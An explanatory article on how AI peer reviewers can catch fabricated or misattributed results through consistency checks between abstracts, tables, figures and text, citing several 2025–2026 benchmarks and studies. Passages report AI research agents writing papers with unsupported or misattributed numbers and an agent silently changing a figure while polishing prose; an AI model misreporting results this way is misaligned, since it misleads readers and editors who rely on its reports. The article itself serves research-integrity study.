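# Consistency checks within a paper as a way for AI reviewers to detect fabricated results

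## What AI reviewers read and what a contradiction shows

A scientific paper usually gives the same result several times. The sample size appears in the abstract, the methods and a table, and the main effect appears in the abstract, the results, a figure and the conclusion. A consistency check is a search for contradictions between these statements. It is one of the few tests for fabricated results available to a reader who has only the manuscript. That reader is increasingly a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

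People were looking for signs of fabrication in research before AI reviewers were. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) traces the statistical search for fabricated data in psychology through several scandals. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn noticed abnormally small standard deviations in the work of the psychologist Lawrence Sanna, and journals later retracted five of Sanna's papers. Nick Brown and James Heathers documented statistical errors and implausible methods in the studies of Nicolas Guéguen, a French social psychologist, in some 50 pages. Other cases required raw data. Three young researchers grew suspicious of Diederik Stapel partly because they found duplicated rows in his data sets, and an investigation then established fabrication in 55 publications. In medicine, researchers have used raw data to distinguish the data of retracted studies from genuine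 data by how often each leading digit occurs. The earlier tools most similar to the AI check need only the printed numbers, such as statcheck for p-values and GRIM for means.

### What an AI reviewer receives

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a manuscript and writes an assessment of it. The model may run alone or in a pipeline, which is a fixed series of prompts and tools around it.

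The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major conference on artificial intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The model read both the submitted PDF and a version converted to text with simple markup. The system looked for errors in five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test the mathematics in two of the stages and search the web in one. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It gave no scores, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that humans make all decisions. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

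So the AAAI-26 system could do calculations with a paper's numbers, but it did not have the files those numbers came from. This is normal. Crone and Green note that psychologists seldom make their data and analyses available. By contrast, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave three reviewing agents all the available files for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of these papers, 83% came with supplementary material and 74% with source code. More files did not simply mean better checking, because the agents lost track of content across long papers and their supplements, which was one of the main sources of their wrong criticisms. Source code is also limited evidence, because it shows how someone could have computed a number but does not record the run that produced it.

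AI reviewing in 2026 goes well beyond one conference. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, offered authors feedback from a Google tool before its January deadline, and the tool processed about 4,500 papers. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set up an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without a language model. Biswas and colleagues cite a *Nature* news report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. The computational biologist Heng Li, a critic of the practice, thinks wholly AI-written reviews are already too common for journal bans to stop (*Is AI review better than human review?*, 2026).

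### How the reviews compare with human ones

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper from October. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal, and the 134 reviews those experts had written. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts under two conditions. In one it had the anonymised manuscript, the experts' instructions and no tools, and in the other it had a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

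EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won in 132 of 134 pairs of AI and human reviews, with no consistent winner in the other two. Three former journal editors, who did not know which review was which, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. An audit then checked claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. It rated claims incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews and 152 of 956 for the human reviews.

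Li objects that an AI judge may favour another AI's reviews because AI systems think alike, and that editors who have not read a paper closely cannot tell how deep a review goes. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that a language model drew up the dimensions of comparison. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this criticism. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

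Li's second objection seems more important for detecting fabricated results. An editor who has only two reviews can see which is more thorough, but not what both missed. The audit is better evidence because it went back to the manuscripts. But it counted false statements in the reviews, and a reviewer can avoid them while overlooking a great deal.

Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey, which drew 5,834 voluntary responses, also rated AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. But they rated AI reviews somewhat more likely to contain technical errors, and some complained of misread tables and equations. Misreading a table can lead an AI reviewer to report a contradiction that is not in the paper.

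### Four ways for a reported number to mislead

A hypothetical paper about a sleep app reports that users improved by 4.2 points on a sleep questionnaire after eight weeks. That sentence could mislead for at least four reasons.

- A fabricated result is one that no real experiment or measurement produced, whatever the author's intent. Example: nobody gave the users the questionnaire at eight weeks.
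- A misattributed number came out of real work, but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Example: 4.2 is the improvement at four weeks.
- An honest error is a slip in typing, copying or calculating. Example: the improvement was 2.4 and somebody swapped the digits.
- Exaggeration starts from a correct number and claims more than it supports. Example: the users did improve by 4.2 points, and the conclusion announces a cure for insomnia.

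Many misattributed numbers are presumably honest errors, such as numbers copied from the wrong row. Crone and Green, like most writers on misconduct, reserve "data fabrication" for intentional acts. The wider definition, which doesn't require intent, is more useful for a reviewer, who cannot see intent in a manuscript. It also covers papers by AI research agents, which are programs that run experiments and write up the results themselves.

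The best evidence that the difference between fabrication and misattribution matters comes from such agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for a public benchmark. Roughly four in five of the claims without proper support gave a number that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only a minority gave a number with no source at all. A reader who assumes that the agent invented an unsupported number in such a paper would therefore usually be wrong. This is one benchmark, though, and human authors may well err in other proportions.

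Alfaqeeh and colleagues could make the distinction because they had the files. The first three examples from the sleep paper look identical in the text, where each is the sentence "users improved by 4.2 points after eight weeks".

### What follows from a contradiction

A contradiction is a set of two or more statements in the same paper that cannot all be true. Suppose the abstract of the sleep paper gives the improvement as 4.2 points and a table gives it as 2.4, for the same users at the same week of the study. At least one figure is false, but the contradiction alone does not show which one or why. Both may be false, since the true improvement could be 3.1. Somebody may have mistyped the abstract or pasted in the four-week result, the table may be left over from an earlier analysis, or the authors may have invented both figures on different days and forgotten the first.

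These checks assume that the two statements describe the same thing, which is often hard to establish. EconoTimes noticed an example in King and Worthington's own paper. The main text and a table report 132 AI wins among 132 decided pairs, while a figure appears to show 134 of 134, with no explanation of the difference. If both counts describe the same comparison, one of them is wrong, but they may describe different comparisons. The study had two AI conditions and a number of further checks. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in one of these checks, the judge also had the full manuscript and preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The figure could also be counting all the pairs judged instead of only those with a clear winner. The mismatch is worth asking the authors about, but it is no reason to suspect that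 anyone made up a result.

If two statements in a paper contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A lack of contradictions doesn't prove that the statements are true, because fabricated results can also be consistent with each other.

According to the introduction of the same Harvard paper, AI reviews make incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The audit counts agree with this, at 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for AI reviews and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human reviews, a ratio of 0.35. This agreement doesn't show that the auditors counted correctly, because any four numbers in the same proportions would have passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the general point that checks of this kind test whether the reported numbers are consistent with one another, not whether the run that supposedly produced a number did produce it.

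Finding no contradictions in a paper is some evidence against fabrication if fabricated papers contradict themselves more often than sound ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they do so and on how many contradictions the reviewer would have caught. The reviewer can't determine either from the manuscript.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage and precision measure how well a reviewer does the check. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct.

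Suppose an experimenter inserts 10 errors into a copy of the sleep paper that is otherwise sound. One AI reviewer reports 8 findings, and 6 of them each identify a different inserted error:

coverage = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

A second reviewer reports 30 findings, 9 of them correct, so its coverage is 90% and its precision 30%. Which reviewer is better depends on how the findings will be used. An author tidying a draft may not mind discarding 21 false alarms to fix three more errors, but those false alarms should matter a good deal to an editor who plans to write to the authors about possible fabrication.

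A reviewer can have high precision and low coverage, or the reverse. One that reports a single, obvious error has a precision of 100% but, in this example, a coverage of only 10%. One that objects to every sentence has full coverage but is useless. Published evaluations often report only one of the two numbers. On a benchmark of 783 errors inserted into published papers, Biswas and colleagues measured a coverage of 64% for the AAAI-26 system, against 43% for a single prompt to a language model. Those figures don't measure how many of the systems' other complaints were wrong. *FabScore*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a tool that checks each reported result against the paper's code. Human evaluators put the tool's precision in detecting fabrications at 98.6%, but that figure doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed.

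Coverage also varies widely between models. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Yet when the same models reviewed the unaltered articles, 605 of 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. This second result doesn't measure precision, because a harsh verdict need not involve a false finding. But it does show that a reviewer can be severe and still miss flaws, and that a long list of complaints is poor evidence that the reviewer compared the abstract with the tables.

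## Reading the paper and listing its claims

The reviewer starts a consistency check by writing a claim list, a table of every claim in the paper and where it appears. A claim is one checkable statement, usually a number together with the quantity, condition and sample it describes. The reviewer finishes the list before comparing any claims, so that someone else can later see which ones it found and which it overlooked.

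Take an invented machine-learning paper that proposes a new way to get a language model to answer school science questions. It reports its results in four places:

- The abstract: accuracy "improves by 14.9%".
- The methods section: the test set has 250 questions, and Table 2 gives averages over three random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so three seeds mean three runs that differ only by chance.
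- Table 2: accuracy is 62.5% for the baseline (the existing method that serves as the comparison) and 71.8% for the new method.
- Table 3, an ablation table: accuracy is 70.4% for the "full method". An ablation removes parts of a method one at a time to see how much each contributes, and one row usually gives the complete method for reference.

The new method's accuracy is 71.8% in one of this paper's tables and apparently 70.4% in the other, and the abstract's 14.9% appears in neither. Someone who reads the paper from start to finish could easily miss these discrepancies, because the method looks good everywhere.

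### From file to text, tables and figures

Most reviewers receive a PDF, which mainly stores the position of each character on the page, so a program has to infer from the spacing which numbers belong to the same table row. LaTeX, the markup language many scientists write in, marks the boundaries between table cells explicitly. It is the better starting point when authors supply it, but it needs cleaning. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes an open-source checker that replaces citations and cross-references with short markers and converts formulas to plain characters before a language model reads the text, which removes a common source of false findings. LaTeX files can also contain commented-out sentences from old drafts that don't appear in the PDF, so the reviewer should take the wording of a claim from the PDF.

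Conversion probably harms consistency checks most when it garbles tables. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 configurations of document-reading software on 4,317 pages. Its critical errors include a changed digit, a decimal point that turns 35 into 3.5, and swapped column headers. The best dedicated parser scored 90.1 out of 100, and the best general vision model, which read the pages directly, scored 85.7. A single critical error takes at least ten points off an otherwise correct page, so these scores are not error rates. The team works at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser, and used its own judgement to set the severity of each error.

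The accuracy of table extraction from scientific papers depends heavily on the tool and on where the tables come from. In *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), the converter Docling scored 0.86 out of 1 for table content on one collection and 0.72 on a collection of preprints. Grobid, which sciwrite-lint uses to parse PDFs, scored 0.51 and 0.31. Merged header cells are one cause of errors. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a table that was extracted correctly from a Word file but incorrectly from the PDF version because its first header line had merged cells. Statistical tables often make sense only with their caption or footnotes, so the converter has to keep those attached.

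Suppose the converter misreads the 71.8 in Table 2 of the example paper as 77.8. The reviewer then reports that the two tables differ by 7.4 points, when they differ by 1.4. If the converter instead swaps the row labels, so that the baseline gets 71.8% and the new method 62.5%, the reviewer makes the serious and false accusation that the abstract claims an improvement where the table shows a decline. Conversion can also hide a contradiction, for instance if a language model that tidies the converted text changes the 70.4 to the 71.8 it read earlier.

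*PaperDoctor* (2026) notes that converting a paper to text loses most of its visual information. Extracting the images recovers some of it, but sciwrite-lint misses charts that a PDF stores as drawing commands, because they have no embedded image to extract. Rendering each whole page as an image captures these charts too.

The simplest protection is to keep both the PDF and the converted text, as the AAAI-26 system did. Biswas and colleagues also told the model when to pay more attention to each, but it still misread some tables. So an AI reviewer should reread both numbers on the page image before it reports a contradiction. It should also log failed conversions separately from faults in the manuscript, as sciwrite-lint does. Otherwise it may report a table as missing from the paper when the software just couldn't read it.

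Evaluations don't always count such mistakes against a reviewer. Kim and colleagues warn graders that the converted papers may contain text-recognition errors, and tell them not to penalise reviewers for pointing these out. That is fair to a reviewer who never saw the original page, but precision measured this way will overstate how safely an editor can put the contradictions a reviewer reports to the authors.

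### The claim list

The claim list for the example paper has six rows:

| No. | Value | Unit | Quantity | Condition | Sample size | Runs | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | %, relative or in points: not stated | improvement in accuracy | new method; comparison not named | not stated | not stated | Abstract |
| 2 | 250 | questions | size of test set | – | – | – | Methods |
| 3 | 3 | random seeds | runs per system | results in Table 2 | – | – | Methods |
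| 4 | 62.5 | % | accuracy | baseline | 250 (claim 2) | 3 (claim 3) | Table 2, row 1 |
| 5 | 71.8 | % | accuracy | new method | 250 (claim 2) | 3 (claim 3) | Table 2, row 2 |
| 6 | 70.4 | % | accuracy | "full method" | not stated | not stated | Table 3, row 1 |

The list for a real paper has many more rows, and some of them contain no numbers. For example, "The new method needs no labelled data" belongs in the list because the methods section could contradict it.

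The columns are meant to stop the reviewer from comparing unlike things. "Improves by 14.9%" could mean 14.9 percentage points or 14.9% of the baseline's accuracy, and the list has to allow for both readings until someone does the arithmetic. "New method" and "full method" are presumably the same system, but the list keeps the paper's wording, and the reviewer decides whether they match when comparing the claims. The list also records the source of any value taken from elsewhere in the paper, such as the 250 in claims 4 and 5.

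"Not stated" is often the most useful entry. A reviewer who makes the natural assumption that Table 3 also averages three runs on the same 250 questions, and enters "3" for the number of runs, rules out an innocent explanation for the 70.4, which is that the ablation was run only once.

Language models also make mistakes when they copy numbers out of a paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe a procedure that guards against this in their own AI reviewer, Skepthical:

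1. Two models from different companies read the PDF independently. Each lists the numerical statements it finds, with a verbatim passage of at least eight consecutive words and the number exactly as printed.
2. A program keeps a statement only if both models gave the same passage, the same number and the same kind of check. It sets the others aside as unverified.
3. A third model gets the passage without the recorded number and reports which number it finds there. If the answer differs, the statement drops out.
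4. Ordinary code does the arithmetic on the statements that remain.

Step 3 catches the error when a model quotes a sentence correctly but records the wrong number from it. It can't catch a wrong digit in the quote itself, but that error reaches step 3 only if the first two models both misread the digit in the same way.

Claims that only one model found never reach the code, which reduces coverage. Skepthical partly makes up for this with another model that reads the whole paper once, looking for numerical errors the first two missed and for quantities whose values differ between distant parts of the paper. Skepthical discards any of this model's findings that rest on a quotation that isn't in the paper.

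The eight-word rule works better for prose than for tables, where a row may contain only "new method" and 71.8. In a table, the row label, column header and caption have to replace the quotation. The system in *RIGOURATE* (2026) numbers every sentence, and its models cite those numbers instead of copying the words, which leaves less room for invented quotations. Using both numbers and quotations seems best, since the number locates the passage and a program can check the quotation to confirm that it is the right one.

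### Three ways to read a paper

How a model goes through the paper affects which contradictions it can find. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, compared three ways of reading:

- **One pass.** The model gets the whole paper at once and reports the errors it sees. Its instructions put mismatches between sections first.
- **Section by section with a shared summary.** A model first summarises the whole paper. It then reviews each section separately with the summary alongside, and a last step merges the findings.
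- **Planned tasks.** A planner writes a set of tasks, such as checking the abstract against the experiments. A retriever collects short quotations for each task, and a specialist judges them. All three are language models with different prompts. The retriever may also search the web, which goes beyond a consistency check.

In the example paper, a model that reads in a single pass has to notice the 70.4 while processing the rest of the paper. A model that reads by section can catch the mismatch if its summary kept the 71.8, but not if the summary records only that the new method beats the baseline. A task to compare the method's accuracy across all tables would find both numbers, provided the planner wrote that task.

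The benchmark consists of 220 papers, all oral presentations at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS in 2025. Tu and colleagues chose these because such papers should contain few obvious errors of their own. Language models then inserted 10 to 20 errors into each, and more than ten per paper survived quality control. The errors fall into eight types:

- manipulated evidence, which includes fabricated results and altered metrics
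- faulty logic in the method
- flawed experimental protocols
- distorted claims
- mismatches between sections
- fabricated references
- missing ethical disclosures
- exaggerated rhetoric.

Many of these aren't contradictions. In the 46 NeurIPS papers, 17.8% of the errors were manipulated evidence, and 22.7% of all errors required a comparison between sections.

Ten models from 2025 read the NeurIPS papers in one pass. The table gives their average results over errors from eight different error-writing models, rounded to whole numbers:

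| Model | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B (text only) | 35 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 35 | 33 |
| Grok-4 | 31 | 47 |
| GLM-4.6 | 31 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (text only) | 21 | 31 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 20 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2 (text only) | 15 | 28 |

GPT-5 found about half of the inserted errors and Doubao a fifth, but Doubao had higher precision. A finding counted as correct only if it matched an inserted error, so pointing out a real flaw in the original paper lowered a model's precision.

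Coverage also depended on which model had inserted the errors. GPT-5 found 72% of the errors it had inserted itself and 37% of those inserted by GLM-4.6. Coverage measured on one model's errors may therefore not carry over to another model's errors, let alone to human ones.

Newer models do much better on a similar test. Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 detailed instructions and measured 81% coverage on machine-learning papers. In the same test, PaperAudit-Bench's detector, which ran planned tasks on a small open model, found under 3% of the errors, so planning evidently doesn't make up for a weak model.

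### What the shared summary adds

Tu and colleagues compared the ways of reading on ICML papers with three pairings of a reviewing model and an error-writing model. They also tested reading by section without the summary. In each cell below, the first figure is coverage of all errors and the second is coverage of errors that required a comparison between sections, both in per cent:

| Reviewing model (source of errors) | One pass | Sections, no summary | Sections with summary | Planned tasks |
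|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (o4-mini) | 35.1 / 53.6 | 45.8 / 46.4 | 48.4 / 56.5 | 57.3 / 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (GPT-5) | 53.8 / 50.0 | 55.4 / 51.4 | 60.7 / 58.3 | 70.3 / 64.7 |
| GPT-5 (GPT-5) | 67.7 / 64.0 | 65.3 / 61.2 | 69.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 73.7 |

Planned tasks did best throughout. Removing the summary lowered performance by 3 to 5 points overall and by 5 to 10 points on errors between sections, such as contradictions. Without the summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more errors in total when it read section by section than when it read the paper in one pass, but it found fewer errors that span sections.

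Models without the summary still found 46% to 61% of the cross-section errors, which is a little surprising. The model that inserted each error also decided whether finding it required a comparison, so some of these errors may look wrong on their own.

More structure didn't always help GPT-5 find manipulated evidence, the type closest to fabricated results. It found 69.0% in one pass, 63.2% when reading by section with the summary, and 78.4% with planned tasks.

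The comparison measures only coverage, so the precision of the two slower methods is unknown and may well be lower. Tu and colleagues warn that planned tasks also produced objections that don't point to errors, such as a request for the exact version of the code.

They also work through one paper with 16 inserted errors. A single pass found 8 of them, reading by section found 10, and planned tasks found 12. All three methods detected that the text gave a success rate of 48.66% while the tables had about 38.66%. Only reading by section found a wrong average in a table, which is a good reason to leave arithmetic to code. No method found the benchmark score changed from 0.6753 to 0.7153 or the computing time changed from 30 hours to 8. Tu and colleagues consider errors like these impossible to verify from the manuscript alone.

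Errors in the abstract were the hardest to find, whichever way the models read. Tu and colleagues compare this to human reviewers, who read the abstract first and let it shape their impressions. Another possible explanation is that abstracts are a natural place for overstatement, and distorted claims and exaggerated rhetoric were among the hardest types of error to detect overall. The published results don't separate the two explanations. Either way, the remedy is to list the abstract's claims first, then find a counterpart for each in the body of the paper or record that there isn't one.

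### Showing a model only the relevant passages

A small experiment from August 2026 suggests that models often fail to compare two statements in a paper, even when they could judge them correctly if shown them side by side. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), from a team based mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand, had four language models read 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. The models answered a long questionnaire about each paper, including a question about contradictions. A human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions, which the team then discussed.

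Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found 1 of the 13 contradictions, and GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none. When the team gave the models only the passages, tables and figures that contained the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results in this second test because of technical problems.

The team attributes the difference to "context rot", meaning that models use information less reliably as the input grows. The papers did fit into the models' input limits, so the problem can't be that part of the text was missing. But at least three other things probably contributed:

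- In the first round, the question about contradictions was one of dozens. A model that has to assess sample sizes, statistics and cancer biology in the same answer may not search very hard.
- The human evaluator had already done the difficult part in the second round by choosing the passages. The team reports no control passages without contradictions, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have raised false alarms.
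- The 13 contradictions were not a complete list. In the full papers, GPT-5 found five genuine ones that the evaluator had missed, and invented or misread two. So 1 of 13 understates what it could do with a full paper.

Even so, these factors are unlikely to explain all of the jump from 1 to 12. The short passages also yielded six more contradictions that the evaluator hadn't noticed. A reviewer should therefore pair passages before asking the model for a judgement. It can use the claim list to find statements about the same quantity, put the quotations side by side with their captions and footnotes, and then have the model check whether both can be true. For claims 5 and 6 of the example paper, the model's input would be little more than the relevant rows of Table 2 and Table 3.

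A model that checks only short passages may miss an explanation elsewhere in the paper. In the example paper, the fact that the ablation used a single seed might appear in an appendix, and a model given only two table rows would then report a contradiction too confidently. When the model reports a contradiction, the reviewer should therefore search the full paper for an explanation.

### What pairing costs

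A list of *n* claims contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the six claims in the example paper make 15. A paper with 60 claims has 1,770 pairs and one with 120 has 7,140, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Some checks need more than two claims. To check the abstract's 14.9%, the reviewer has to compare it with both accuracies from Table 2, and 120 claims contain 280,840 groups of three.

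Only claims that concern the same quantity need to be compared. If the 120 claims fall into 30 groups of four, 180 pairs remain. A claim about a change, such as the 14.9%, goes into the same group as the values from which the authors presumably calculated it. Software can do part of this sorting by similarity of meaning. Samsonau uses a similarity filter for a related task, choosing which sections of a cited paper to compare with a claim. For a typical paper with 50 references, the filter reduces the number of model calls from about 2,000 to about 800.

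Sorting claims into groups risks separating ones that belong together. A reviewer that files "full method" and "new method" under different systems will never compare 70.4 with 71.8. Loose groups cost more and produce more false alarms, but they are safer because later checks can reject a false alarm but can't recover a missed comparison. For a paper of ordinary length, loose groups plus one final pass over the whole text are probably worth the money. With a long supplement, the reviewer may have to limit its comparisons, and it should then start with the claims in the abstract.

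## Comparing text, tables, figures and conclusions

Once the claim list is complete, the reviewer compares the parts of the paper with one another, working from the abstract to the conclusions. Many apparent conflicts involve different quantities, conditions or samples, so the reviewer also looks for an innocent explanation for each one.

### The abstract and the main table

The reviewer looks up every number from the abstract in the main results table. In the example paper, the abstract's 14.9% seems to inflate the gain in Table 2, which is only 9.3 points. Measured against the baseline's accuracy, however, the two numbers match:

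71.8 − 62.5 = 9.3 percentage points

9.3 / 62.5 = 0.149, or 14.9%

The abstract and the table agree. They would conflict if the figure in the abstract were "14.9 percentage points", or a number that fits neither reading, such as 19.4%. The reviewer should also consider whether the numbers in an abstract are rounded, averaged over several data sets or taken from only the best one.

Discrepancies of this kind can be small or large. Zubeldia and colleagues planted several in the abstracts of real papers to test AI reviewers. In one abstract they changed the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35, and in another they changed −1.5 to −5.1. A third abstract gave results for 140 dwarf galaxies, but the body mentioned 14 and a table had 14 rows. Counting table rows is therefore useful, because it gives a sample size that doesn't depend on a number typed by hand.

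Parts of a paper can also conflict about things other than numbers. At Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers with AI agents as lead authors, three language models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that all three flagged mismatches between one paper's abstract and its body. They quote a review that identifies conflicting claims about the top prognostic biomarker, the measurable trait that best predicts how a disease will develop. The paper named the gene SV2A in one place and GRIN2A in another. Perhaps one gene had the strongest association with the outcome and the other had the smallest p-value. If so, the paper should have explained this. It is encouraging that three different models flagged the problem, but Bianchi and colleagues chose the example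 to illustrate what AI reviewers can catch, and they don't report how many such mismatches the models missed.

Human authors made these mistakes long before language models did. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* summarises a 2002 study by Harris, which found that 13% of abstracts in a sample from psychology journals contained information that the article contradicted or left out. A mismatch between abstract and body on its own is therefore weak evidence of fabrication.

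### Prose and tables

A number in the results text should match the table cell it describes, allowing for rounding. Table 2 of the example paper lists 71.8%, which can be rounded to "about 72%" in the text but not written as "78.1%".

Finding the table cell that a sentence refers to is difficult, especially in complex tables. *TableTale* (2026) presents a tool that links sentences to table cells. Its language model resolved 75.4% of mentions correctly, with an accuracy of 87.9% on simple tables and 62.0% on complex ones. A reviewer with that accuracy would compare more than a third of the numbers cited from a complex table with the wrong cell, and most of those comparisons would look like conflicts. It should therefore reread the row label, column header and caption before it reports a conflict.

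An Agents4Science reviewer found an R² of 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in its Table 1. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. Rounding can't explain the difference, but the values may come from two models with different variables.

AI agents that revise papers are a newer source of such conflicts. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, describe how an agent polishing a results paragraph can change 81.8% to 84.8% while the table keeps the true value. To see how AI reviewers react, they changed five numbers in the prose of each of 60 recent papers, so that each contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes then reviewed the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted a wrong number, but scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100.

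The count includes wrong numbers quoted in a review's summary, where the model may just be repeating the paper's claims without noticing the error. The scores are hardly more informative, because removing the experiments section and every table lowered them by less than 10 points with each of the three models. An editor who wants to know whether a paper's prose matches its tables should ask for the individual comparisons and ignore the score.

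### One table and another

When the same system appears in two tables, its results should be the same in both. In the example paper, one system scores 71.8% in Table 2 but 70.4% in Table 3, a difference of three or four of the 250 questions.

The two accuracies conflict unless the authors tested the method on a different split (portion of the data) or in a different configuration. They may have run the ablation with one seed instead of three, on a validation set, or with a smaller model to save money. If a caption, footnote or appendix states such a difference, there is no conflict. If the paper reports the same settings for both tables, the results contradict each other. If the settings are not given, the reviewer should ask the authors.

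Other rows can help in the last case. If Table 3 also includes the baseline, with the same 62.5% accuracy as in Table 2, a different split becomes a poor explanation, because it would probably have changed the baseline's score too.

### Figures, text and tables

Figures can disagree with the rest of a paper in more ways than tables can. The reviewer compares the plotted values with those in the table, the direction of each curve with its description in the text, the axis labels and units with the text, and the caption with what the figure shows.

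Values read from a chart are approximate. If the example paper had a bar chart with an axis from 0 to 100, a bar slightly above 70 would fit both 71.8 and 70.4, so a reviewer couldn't use it to tell which table is right. A bar at 80 would conflict with both. Even a clear difference may have an innocent cause, for instance if the figure shows a single run and the table shows an average.

Mismatches among text, figures, tables and equations are common. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers had pointed out at least one mismatch in 17.0% of submissions to ICLR 2025, and names copy-and-paste mistakes, outdated results and inconsistent notation as causes. The benchmark contains 384 such inconsistencies from 353 submissions, most often within a single figure (23.7%) or between a figure and the text (21.9%).

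Even human reviewers can see a conflict between results that measure different things. In one disputed case from the benchmark, a table counts how often a search procedure selected each option over 32 random starts, while a figure shows how well the systems performed after training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Figures Disagree with Text* that the two rankings can differ without contradiction, because the option selected most often may not perform best.

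Models from 2025 were not very good at judging figure mismatches even when they received only the figure and the relevant text. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 figures from papers in a biomedical archive and edited the accompanying text, either changing a number or replacing a word for a trend with its opposite. The models had to say whether the text and figure disagreed and, if so, quote the smallest passage that was wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini did best at detecting disagreements with 66.3%, while GPT-5 scored 60.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35.7%. The best score for quoting the wrong passage was 37.3 out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models thus often noticed an error without being able to locate it, which is of little use to an editor.

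Models tested on PRISMM-Bench get even more help, because they are told that an inconsistency exists and choose from four descriptions of it. GPT-5 picked the right description 63.8% of the time when it saw only the conflicting parts, 58.1% when it saw the full page and 46.9% when it saw the whole paper, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Finding a figure mismatch without a hint

An ordinary reviewer isn't told that a paper contains a mismatch. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this situation with 31 complete manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench, each with a mismatch that a human reviewer had documented. In one manuscript, a caption describes three setups, one each for mixed, visual and textual input, but the diagram shows a photograph as input to the textual setup.

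Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the page images and a neutral request for a critical review. In half of the runs the team also drew a border around a figure, which made no clear difference. Two models then graded the 1,445 reviews on a scale of four outcomes. The outcomes are nested, so a review that diagnoses the conflict also counts as having raised a concern and mentioned the figure:

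| Furthest outcome | Reviews that stopped here | Reviews that got at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the flawed figure | 39.4% | 100% |
| Mentions it | 34.2% | 60.6% |
| Raises a concern about it | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Diagnoses the documented conflict | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time in a matched comparison and a sound figure next to it 53.6% of the time, so a mention is not evidence that the model checked the figure. Even the 3.3% diagnosis rate is probably too high, because two members of the team rechecked a sample of the accepted diagnoses and confirmed only 10 of the 19 they could decide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses, and all the other models combined produced 10.

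In a second experiment the team varied the prompt, with 186 reviews for each version:

| Prompt | Raised a concern | Diagnosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Instruction to check for contradictions | 23.1% | 7.0% |
| Name of the flawed figure | 82.3% | 20.4% |
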